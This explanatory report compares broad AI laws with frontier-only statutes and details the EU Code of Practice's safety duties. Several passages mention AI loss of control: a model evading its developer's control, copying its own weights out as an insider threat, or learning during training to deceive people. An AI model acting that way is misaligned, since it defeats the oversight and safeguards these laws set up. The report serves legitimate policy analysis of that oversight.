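# Broad AI Laws and Frontier-Only Statutes as Places for Rules on Catastrophic Risk

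## Two kinds of AI law and the risks they are asked to cover

A broad (or "horizontal") AI law regulates artificial intelligence across many sectors and uses, usually with stricter duties for riskier uses. A frontier-only statute places duties only on the few companies that develop the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known broad law. California enacted the first frontier-only statute in the United States in September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and New York and Illinois have since followed. Either kind of law can include rules against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The EU and South Korea put such rules in broad laws, while the three US states wrote separate statutes. Colorado's broad law, enacted in 2024, had no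 such rules.

### Frontier models and the FLOP

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Some models do one job, such as spotting fraudulent card payments. Others can write, program, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. American statutes call these foundation models, and the EU calls them general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability.

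That limit moves every few months, and a statute needs a test that a company can apply to itself. Legislators have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. (Engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, but the laws count the total.) California set its threshold at 10^26 operations. A machine that performs a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach that total, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips.

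California's statute, reproduced as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, adds up the computing power used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training on an existing model. The total measures the effort that went into a model rather than what the model can do. California's legislators seem to have seen this weakness, because they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether the definition needs updating. The department must consider whether a company can tell before it starts training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

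### Catastrophic risk and everyday harm

Catastrophic risk is a defined term in these statutes, and it is narrower than the everyday phrase. In Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

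- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user, which people in the field call loss of control.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's statute, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU instead uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable models.

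The American definition excludes information that a person could find in much the same form elsewhere, as well as lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents, however large the total. The cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude an attack that a person directs step by step using a frontier model. The legislature was also cautious about how likely these risks are. Its findings express "concern" that advanced systems "could have" dangerous capabilities if developers do not take reasonable precautions.

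Broad laws started from a worry about unfair treatment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the EU law, justifies the rules with the example of a person who cannot find out whether an AI system treated them unfairly in a hiring decision or an application for public benefits. Colorado's 2024 Act, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, centered on "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race or disability. Its duties applied to "consequential decisions" on matters such as schooling, jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. In *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts New York's law, which deals with catastrophic harm, with most state AI laws and proposals, which deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers.

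The two kinds of harm call for different legal mechanisms. An unfair loan refusal harms an identifiable person, who can complain. Colorado's Act would have given that person the main reasons for the refusal, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. An appeal cannot undo the release of a pathogen, so rules on catastrophic risk have to work before the harm occurs. That can mean before a company sells the model, or while only its own staff are using it.

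Broad AI laws do cover some systems whose failure could kill many people. The EU treats AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. South Korea's list of "high-impact" uses includes drinking water, energy supply and nuclear facilities, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). But these provisions cover the AI that an operator installs in the plant, not a general-purpose model that an outsider uses to attack it.

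### Risk tiers

Most broad laws sort uses of AI into tiers. The EU Act has four, and the personnel office of an ordinary company could run into all of them:

- The spam filter on the office's inbox poses minimal risk, and the Act adds no duties.
- A chatbot that answers applicants' questions poses limited risk. Applicants have to know that they are dealing with a machine.
- Software that sorts CVs is high-risk, because it can shut people out of work. Its provider has to meet a long list of requirements before selling it, and the employer has duties too.
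- Software that infers employees' emotions at work is on the Act's list of banned practices, apart from narrow exceptions. The list grew to nine in December 2026.

South Korea's law, usually called the AI Basic Act in English, has fewer risk tiers. *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, describes a "high-impact" category with the strictest duties on use, transparency duties for AI that generates text or images, and no banned practices. Providers of most AI systems have few or no obligations. Korea also treats hiring and loan assessments as high-impact, so the CV sorter would fall into a similar category there.

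### Rules on uses, models and developers

Use-based rules assign a tier according to what the software does, such as sorting CVs, and place duties on whoever sells or uses AI for that purpose. Model-based rules apply to the underlying language model, which could be the same in a chatbot, a CV sorter and a tool that nobody has classified. A use-based rule works reasonably well for hiring software because the vendor advertises what it is for. Someone planning a biological attack will not declare that purpose, which leaves little basis for applying the rule.

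A model-based rule is based on what a model can do, or on a proxy such as training computation, and it binds the company that trained the model whatever its customers do later. The EU Act contains both kinds of rule. According to the European Parliament's summary, it regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Some general-purpose models fall into a stricter class, those "with systemic risk". Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* lists scale, capability and level of deployment among the criteria for this class.

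Some duties apply to the company itself. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained or started to train a frontier model, and a "large" frontier developer if its revenue also exceeds a set limit. A ban on punishing employees who raise safety concerns is a rule about the developer and applies even between releases, whereas a report due whenever a new model comes out is a rule about the model. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), the frontier part of Connecticut's 2026 law consists of rules about the developer, which protect whistleblowers and require an internal channel for their reports.

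This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between broad and frontier-only laws. Frontier-only statutes regulate models and developers, while broad laws mainly regulate uses and may also include rules on models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had three categories of risk, and the Council (which represents the member states) and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models when they revised the text. South Korea's law has 43 numbered articles, many of them on promoting the industry. The English contents list of the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) shows only one article with a general duty to ensure AI safety, Article 32, which applies to systems above a computation threshold.

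Colorado, by contrast, removed the duties for developers of general-purpose models from its bill. As introduced in 2024, these included a copyright policy, a summary of the training data and technical information for businesses that build on the model. The amended text contains duties on discrimination and a duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the enacted law, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), matches that text. Even the deleted duties concerned documentation and copyright. The Act would not have reached a model that helped somebody build a weapon, because the model would have made no consequential decision about a Colorado resident.

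### Codes, standards and decrees

Few of these laws contain everything a company needs to know to comply. Legislators tend to write a general duty, such as "identify and mitigate risks", and leave the detail to a document that specialists can draft and revise without a new vote.

In the EU the main device is the harmonised standard. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard. Once the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who follows it complies with the matching requirements. This has gone slowly for the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission made its request in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The delay was one reason the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed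 the high-risk rules. That amending regulation dates from 8 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice, drafted with industry and outside experts, that sets out one accepted way of meeting the Act's general duties. Following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. The law firm Arendt notes that, as a fallback, the Commission may itself adopt "common specifications" for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

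South Korea relies on presidential decrees. Its Act passed without a computation threshold for Article 32, so the frontier duty had no definite scope until the government set the threshold. Colorado's 2024 Act authorised the attorney general to write rules and referred businesses to two outside documents, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. California leaves most of the detail to the companies. A large frontier developer writes and publishes its own safety framework covering topics listed in the statute, and is then legally required to comply with it.

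### The main laws and their dates

A law can be in force for years before most of its duties apply. The EU Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Cullen International, *EU AI Act timeline*, 2025). Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its chapter on models from August 2025. Enforcement of the model rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, and the last of the high-risk rules will not apply until August 2028.

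Colorado's 2024 Act was replaced before its duties took effect. The legislature moved their start date from February to 30 June 2026, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts. The new law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), covers automated decisions about individuals and, like the 2024 Act, has no frontier duties. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law's start.

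New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, a deal described in National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois staggered the start dates in its law, with the safety framework and independent audits starting in a second phase, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

South Korea was the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier systems, as Jie (2026) reported for the Korea Herald in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. By then, however, the EU's model chapter had applied for more than five months and California's statute for three weeks. China has no single law of either kind, and its regulators instead issue separate measures for particular types of AI.

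The table gives eight of the laws in order of enactment.

| Law | Type | Enacted | In force | Frontier duties | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Broad | 17 May 2024 | Duties never took effect | None | Colorado General Assembly; Wiley Rein |
| EU AI Act | Broad | Published 12 July 2024 | 1 August 2024; duties in stages to 2 August 2028 | Yes, in the chapter on general-purpose models | Cullen International; European Parliament |
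| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Broad | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Yes, in Article 32 | CSET |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier-only | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | Goodwin |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier-only | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Yes | National Law Review; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement | Broad, but only for automated decisions | 14 May 2026 | Duties from 1 January 2027 | None | Colorado General Assembly |
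| Connecticut, 2026 Act | Broad, as a bundle of separate rules | 29 May 2026 | October 2026 to January 2028, by provision | Whistleblower protection and internal reporting only | Wiley Rein |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier-only | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes | Wilson Sonsini; Illinois General Assembly |

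## The arguments for each kind of law

Advocates of broad AI laws and advocates of frontier-only statutes disagree about how to regulate well, and also about which bill can pass and what later legislatures will do to it.

### The case for a broad law

Most of the arguments for a broad law come from people who were discussing something else, such as what to do after a bill fails. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered only frontier models and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and very costly damage. Rob Wiblin, a host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, asked on X whether people worried about extinction from AI should now join a "popular front" to campaign for an omnibus bill that contained SB 1047 and also addressed the grievances of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation.

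A wide bill can attract people who would never lobby over catastrophic risk alone. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that industry has been organised at every stage of AI legislation, while the public has not. Dean Ball, a policy writer, quoted Wiblin's question in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* and urged safety advocates to reject the idea. But he noted that more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had joined the campaign for SB 1047, though some of them dismissed catastrophic risk, so a narrow bill had already drawn in part of the wider coalition.

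A broad law can also give frontier duties a regulator from the start. Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) describes lawmaking on a new technology as a race between legislators, who need time to learn which rules are right, and the industry, which meanwhile gains the political strength to block them. One of his remedies is to put AI under a named agency early, because firms that face several overlapping agencies can pick the friendliest. This could be an existing agency, though Callander thinks a new one dedicated to AI would be harder for the industry to capture. An existing agency's powers may also not fit frontier models. In 2026, LawAI, a legal think tank, criticised the US government for acting hurriedly against an AI company under powers not designed for such systems, and called for new legislation.

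A broad law would also give companies one set of definitions and penalties to learn for all their AI products. In the United States, this argument is mainly about federal versus state law. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for a clear national framework from Congress. A federal statute covering only frontier models would give their developers the same relief from differing state rules, so the argument gives little reason to prefer a broad law.

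The EU's AI Act is the best example of how a broad bill can let legislators pass frontier duties before attention moves elsewhere. They were already considering the Act when ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political subject, so they could add a chapter instead of starting a new bill. That chapter was law before international meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption, a shift described in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

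Connecticut also used a broad bill, but it produced far fewer frontier rules. According to The Framework Newsletter (2026), the state's Senate voted 32 to 4 in April 2026 to pass a 64-page bill that covered frontier safety alongside workforce academies and companion chatbots. The resulting Act's only frontier rules are on whistleblowers.

### The case for a frontier-only statute

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose rules that apply to a company based on its size and research spending. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science policy office.) They count five to ten firms in the United States that build frontier systems, few enough that a regulator could know each by name. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a government can follow frontier development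 without a massive increase in its own capacity. Caputo (2025) adds that rules on a few large companies place the burden on firms that can bear it rather than on users.

Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with Texas House Bill 1709, a broad bill that state legislators considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job, a loan, insurance or health care. The bill defined a decision loosely enough to include small steps toward a final one. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might therefore have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have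 had the same problem.

There is some evidence that broad technology laws burden small firms disproportionately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that has applied to nearly all businesses since 2018. One of them, by Frey and Presidente, found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the loss. These studies do not measure the gain in privacy.

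Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that use-based rules come too late for the worst risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a business that later buys access to it has little chance of noticing. This is a good objection to the Texas bill but a much weaker one to the EU Act, which is broad and also regulates models directly. The remaining arguments for a frontier-only statute over a law like the EU Act are that it would be simpler, easier to enforce, and kept out of disputes over other AI issues.

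Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the simplicity of a frontier-only law with a sample trigger that needs two short definitions and covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. A 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises a federal frontier bill, the FRONTIER Act, for leaving out technical standards and handing technical decisions to outside experts. The trigger and the bill are both short partly because they postpone the hard question of how much safety to require. That is acceptable to people who think a frontier law's first purpose is to find out how large the risks are. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governance strategy, recommends avoiding overregulation for now while governments gather the information and powers they need to act competently later.

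Expert enforcement matters because governments have few people who understand frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a broad law would spread those people too thinly. A 2026 *Lawfare* article discusses a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and a government agency would supervise it. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, and the article's answer is to design its governance carefully. The danger seems real because the body would have so few members, and they employ many of the people who know enough to staff it.

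A frontier-only statute avoids quarrels over hiring and credit because it has no such rules for opponents to attack. If a legislature later regrets its separate rules on automated loan decisions, it has no reason to change the frontier duties. After the SB 1047 veto, Ball advised dividing the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and seeking agreement on any one of them. He feared that an alliance with every group that had a complaint about AI would turn the safety movement into a general campaign against the technology.

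### Who organises against which law

These claims depend on who will fight a bill, which political scientists have theorized about for decades. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it because members of a large group will not voluntarily contribute to a common benefit that each of them receives regardless.

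Suppose a law would cost an industry $100 million and a campaign to stop it costs $5 million. If the industry consists of five equal firms, each would save $20 million, so any one of them would profit by paying for the whole campaign. If it consists of 10,000 equal businesses, each would save $10,000, and an equal share of the campaign would cost each only $500. But no single contribution changes the result, and a business that pays nothing still benefits if the campaign succeeds. Olson argues that large groups can overcome this problem through either coercion or a separate benefit for members only. The American Medical Association, for example, attracted doctors with its journals and with help in malpractice suits, and its lobbying strength was a by-product.

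The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, gives his names for the four combinations, and *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) describes the politics he expected from each.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | What to expect |
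|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Two organised sides bargain, and keep trying to renegotiate |
| Many | A few | Client politics | The beneficiaries win quietly and avoid publicity |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Politicians campaign against an "evil", and opponents are organised |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Little organised conflict; ideas about the role of government matter most |

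A frontier-only statute fits entrepreneurial politics because its costs fall on a few very rich firms, while its benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, goes to everyone. A broad law is closer to majoritarian politics because thousands of businesses share the costs. Olson's theory suggests that those businesses will struggle to organise. He thought that single industries had disproportionate power over questions special to them, but that business as a whole did not. On this reading, the broad law should be easier to pass.

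Olson's own evidence also supports the opposite prediction. A broad AI law would fall on banks, insurers, hospitals and employers, many of which already have associations. Olson noted that 153 of the 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members, few enough to organise easily. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, counts 13,776 organisations with representatives in Washington in 2006, of which 47 per cent were companies or trade and business associations. These groups can add an AI bill to their existing agendas.

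Callander lists four sources of a group's political power: the votes it can deliver, public sympathy, money, and the spread of its votes across districts. Frontier developers have plenty of money, so a few rich firms may defeat a narrow bill. A broad bill would cover hospitals and local employers, which have staff and customers almost everywhere. It can therefore give nearly every legislator a constituent with a reason to object, and thousands of ordinary businesses may defeat it. The theory does not determine which danger is greater.

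Several things complicate both predictions. Laws sometimes pass despite opposition from a few organised firms. Gustavsson gives Wilson's example of American car safety laws, which passed in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised businesses. Large companies may also want a law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that they have far more at stake in the content of AI legislation than any individual voter, and are well placed to obtain laws that suit them. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, in which firms that profit from a rule ally with campaigners who sincerely believe in it. A revenue limit weakens a large developer's motive to support a law, because it exempts the smaller rivals that the developer might like to burden.

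Another difficulty DeLong mentions is that often nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs. An employer reading the Texas bill's definition of a decision could hardly have told whether it would bear any. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* avoids Wilson's categories for a different reason, which is that politics itself determines who bears the costs. Sponsors of a frontier-only bill openly decide this when they set a threshold, accepting a few rich opponents to avoid thousands of smaller ones.

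### Five questions for the record

Theoretical arguments support both kinds of law, so the choice between them depends on what has happened to actual bills and laws. Five questions follow from the arguments.

1. **Do frontier duties become law more often on their own or inside a broad law?** An answer has to count the failures as well as the successes. It also has to count broad bills that passed after legislators removed the frontier duties, since those are failures for this purpose.

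2. **How much do the duties require?** A bill may pass because its sponsors took out whatever the companies minded. Even before the veto of SB 1047, Eleveld, in *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, complained that the tech lobby had severely weakened it. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in 2026 by an advocacy group, goes further: no law on the books requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A useful test is whether a duty makes a developer do anything that it was not already doing.

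3. **Which developers, models and harms do the duties cover?** CSIS judges that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. Supporters of narrow statutes may not see that as an advantage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values thresholds because they direct regulators' attention to the companies that most need it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, warns that overly strict and broad rules could deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much. What matters most here is whether a law reaches the companies and the catastrophes that prompted it.

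4. **Do the duties last?** Wilson distinguished between adopting a new policy and amending an old one. A new policy usually needs a dramatic event, exceptional leadership or a change in opinion, while amendments depend more on who gains and who loses. Gustavsson adds that people may measure their gains from the law as it stands. Seen that way, an exemption for one industry benefits a few and costs everyone else a little, which is client politics, and the industry has the advantage. A broad law has many industries in a position to ask, and a revision that starts with hiring rules could spread to the frontier duties. A frontier-only statute has few petitioners, but all of them want changes to the same duties.

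5. **Does a competent regulator use its powers?** DeLong takes from Wilson's book the idea that officials work mainly to avoid whatever their agency regards as a catastrophe. Drug regulators feared approving a harmful medicine more than they feared the deaths that a delay might cause. An office with thousands of hiring complaints on its desk may come to see unfair hiring as its main danger, and an office that deals only with frontier developers is more likely to worry about a dangerous model. The evidence to look for is expert staff, demands for information, orders and fines. A lack of fines in a law's first months proves little.

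## What the EU AI Act requires of frontier developers

Six of the EU AI Act's 113 articles cover general-purpose models (Chapter V, Articles 51 to 56). The Act's risk tiers classify uses of AI and don't apply in this chapter, which has two levels of its own. Every provider, meaning a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, has documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have safety duties.

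### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other businesses build on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the bar rises as those models improve. The definition sets no numerical threshold for harm like California's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it does not require a single incident, so it can include harm that builds up over many small events.

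Under the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model falls into the class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model also falls into the class if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

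A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, says that providers know early that a model will cross the threshold because training a large model takes a great deal of planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance. The provider can use the notification to argue that its model does not belong in the class, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself, under the wording in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The AI Office can therefore learn of a powerful model while it is still in training.

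The chapter is less clear about models that a company does not release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, counts a model as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff do everyday work with an unreleased frontier model may therefore already have duties under the chapter, while one that uses the model only for research may not. This distinction matters because frontier developers now use their models to do much of their research.

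### The duties in the articles

All providers must draw up technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These duties do little about catastrophic risk beyond giving regulators documents to inspect.

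The safety duties are in Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model with protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies;
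- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

This list takes up about 120 words in the Act. It is hard to reconcile with the claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, since the Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk and have adequate cybersecurity. But the article doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much, how many days make a delay "undue", or what kind of attacker the security must withstand. A company could interpret each of these requirements weakly and still believe it was obeying the law.

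### Why a code supplies the detail

The text is short partly because EU product law usually leaves the detail to technical standards. It probably also reflects how little anybody knew, since a statute that named particular tests in 2024 would have been out of date within a year or two. Because standards take years, the Act provides for codes of practice in the meantime. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code of Practice as a tool to make compliance easier while outside bodies develop the standards.

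Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting codes of practice written. A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types and sources of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing it. The AI Office may invite all providers to help draft the codes, and civil society groups, academics and businesses that use the models may support the work. The codes were due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

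Independent experts led the drafting in working groups. Three groups dealt with safety and security, one of them chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts wrote several drafts and took comments through an EU survey and workshops with providers. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared in March 2025 and was the last version open to comment. The final Code came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two chapters apply to all providers and concern Article 53.

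The Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk. It expands the article's 120 words into ten commitments spanning more than 35 pages. CSET called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

### The steps of the Safety and Security chapter

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a company's standing plan for managing systemic risk. The plan sets the points during development when the company will run quick tests, for example after a certain amount of training. It also defines tiers of risk, the protections required at each tier, and who is responsible for what. The company must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The company must approve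 the plan within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. After release, it must review the plan at least once a year.

The next step is to identify the risks. Four are compulsory for every model in the class:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
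- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first two closely match the American definition of catastrophic risk. The third is broader because it includes help to human attackers, which California's wording seems to leave out. The fourth has no American counterpart. The company must also review a wider list, including major accidents, public mental health and threats to democratic processes, and decide which are systemic risks for its model. It then writes scenarios of how each risk might occur.

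Suppose a new model is very good at biology. To analyse the weapons risk, the company gathers background information, perhaps by reviewing the literature and interviewing experts. It then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, such as a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The company uses the results to work out how an attack might unfold and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable because nobody can calculate these odds with much confidence, but it makes companies hard to compare.

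Analysis continues after release, when the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety protections. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and it can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must use measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For biology, the tiers might run from repeating textbook material to guiding a novice through the production of a known pathogen. The company adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around its protections. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the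 risk. That can mean keeping the model off the market or recalling it.

This is much firmer than anything in Article 55. But the company writes and applies the criteria itself, though it has to justify them to the AI Office, and the Code gives no figure for how much risk is too much.

Safety mitigations have to hold up against people who try to defeat them. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and releasing it first to a small group of vetted users. For security, the company names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, including an AI model trying to copy itself out, and outside groups not working for a state. The Code describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code does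 not name government hackers, but companies must plan for any other attackers they expect. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

A company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. If it used no external evaluators, it has to justify that. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business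 days late if it sends a shorter one first. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The public sees at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines in days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The same deadlines apply if the company reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

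| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

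A company has longer to report a death than a failed power grid, probably because the grid failure can get much worse within days. It sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha. An earlier copy of the list had 28 names. Eight of those no longer appear, including little-known names such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and one new company has joined. No well-known frontier developer has left.

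xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. For catastrophic risk, it is in the same position as a full signatory. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign, and the Commission's list still does not include it. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing. The companies with the strongest public models therefore support the Code, but some of the main developers of models that anyone can download and modify do not. Their absence is more serious than the number of missing signatures suggests, because such models are harder to control after release.

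### What a signature is worth

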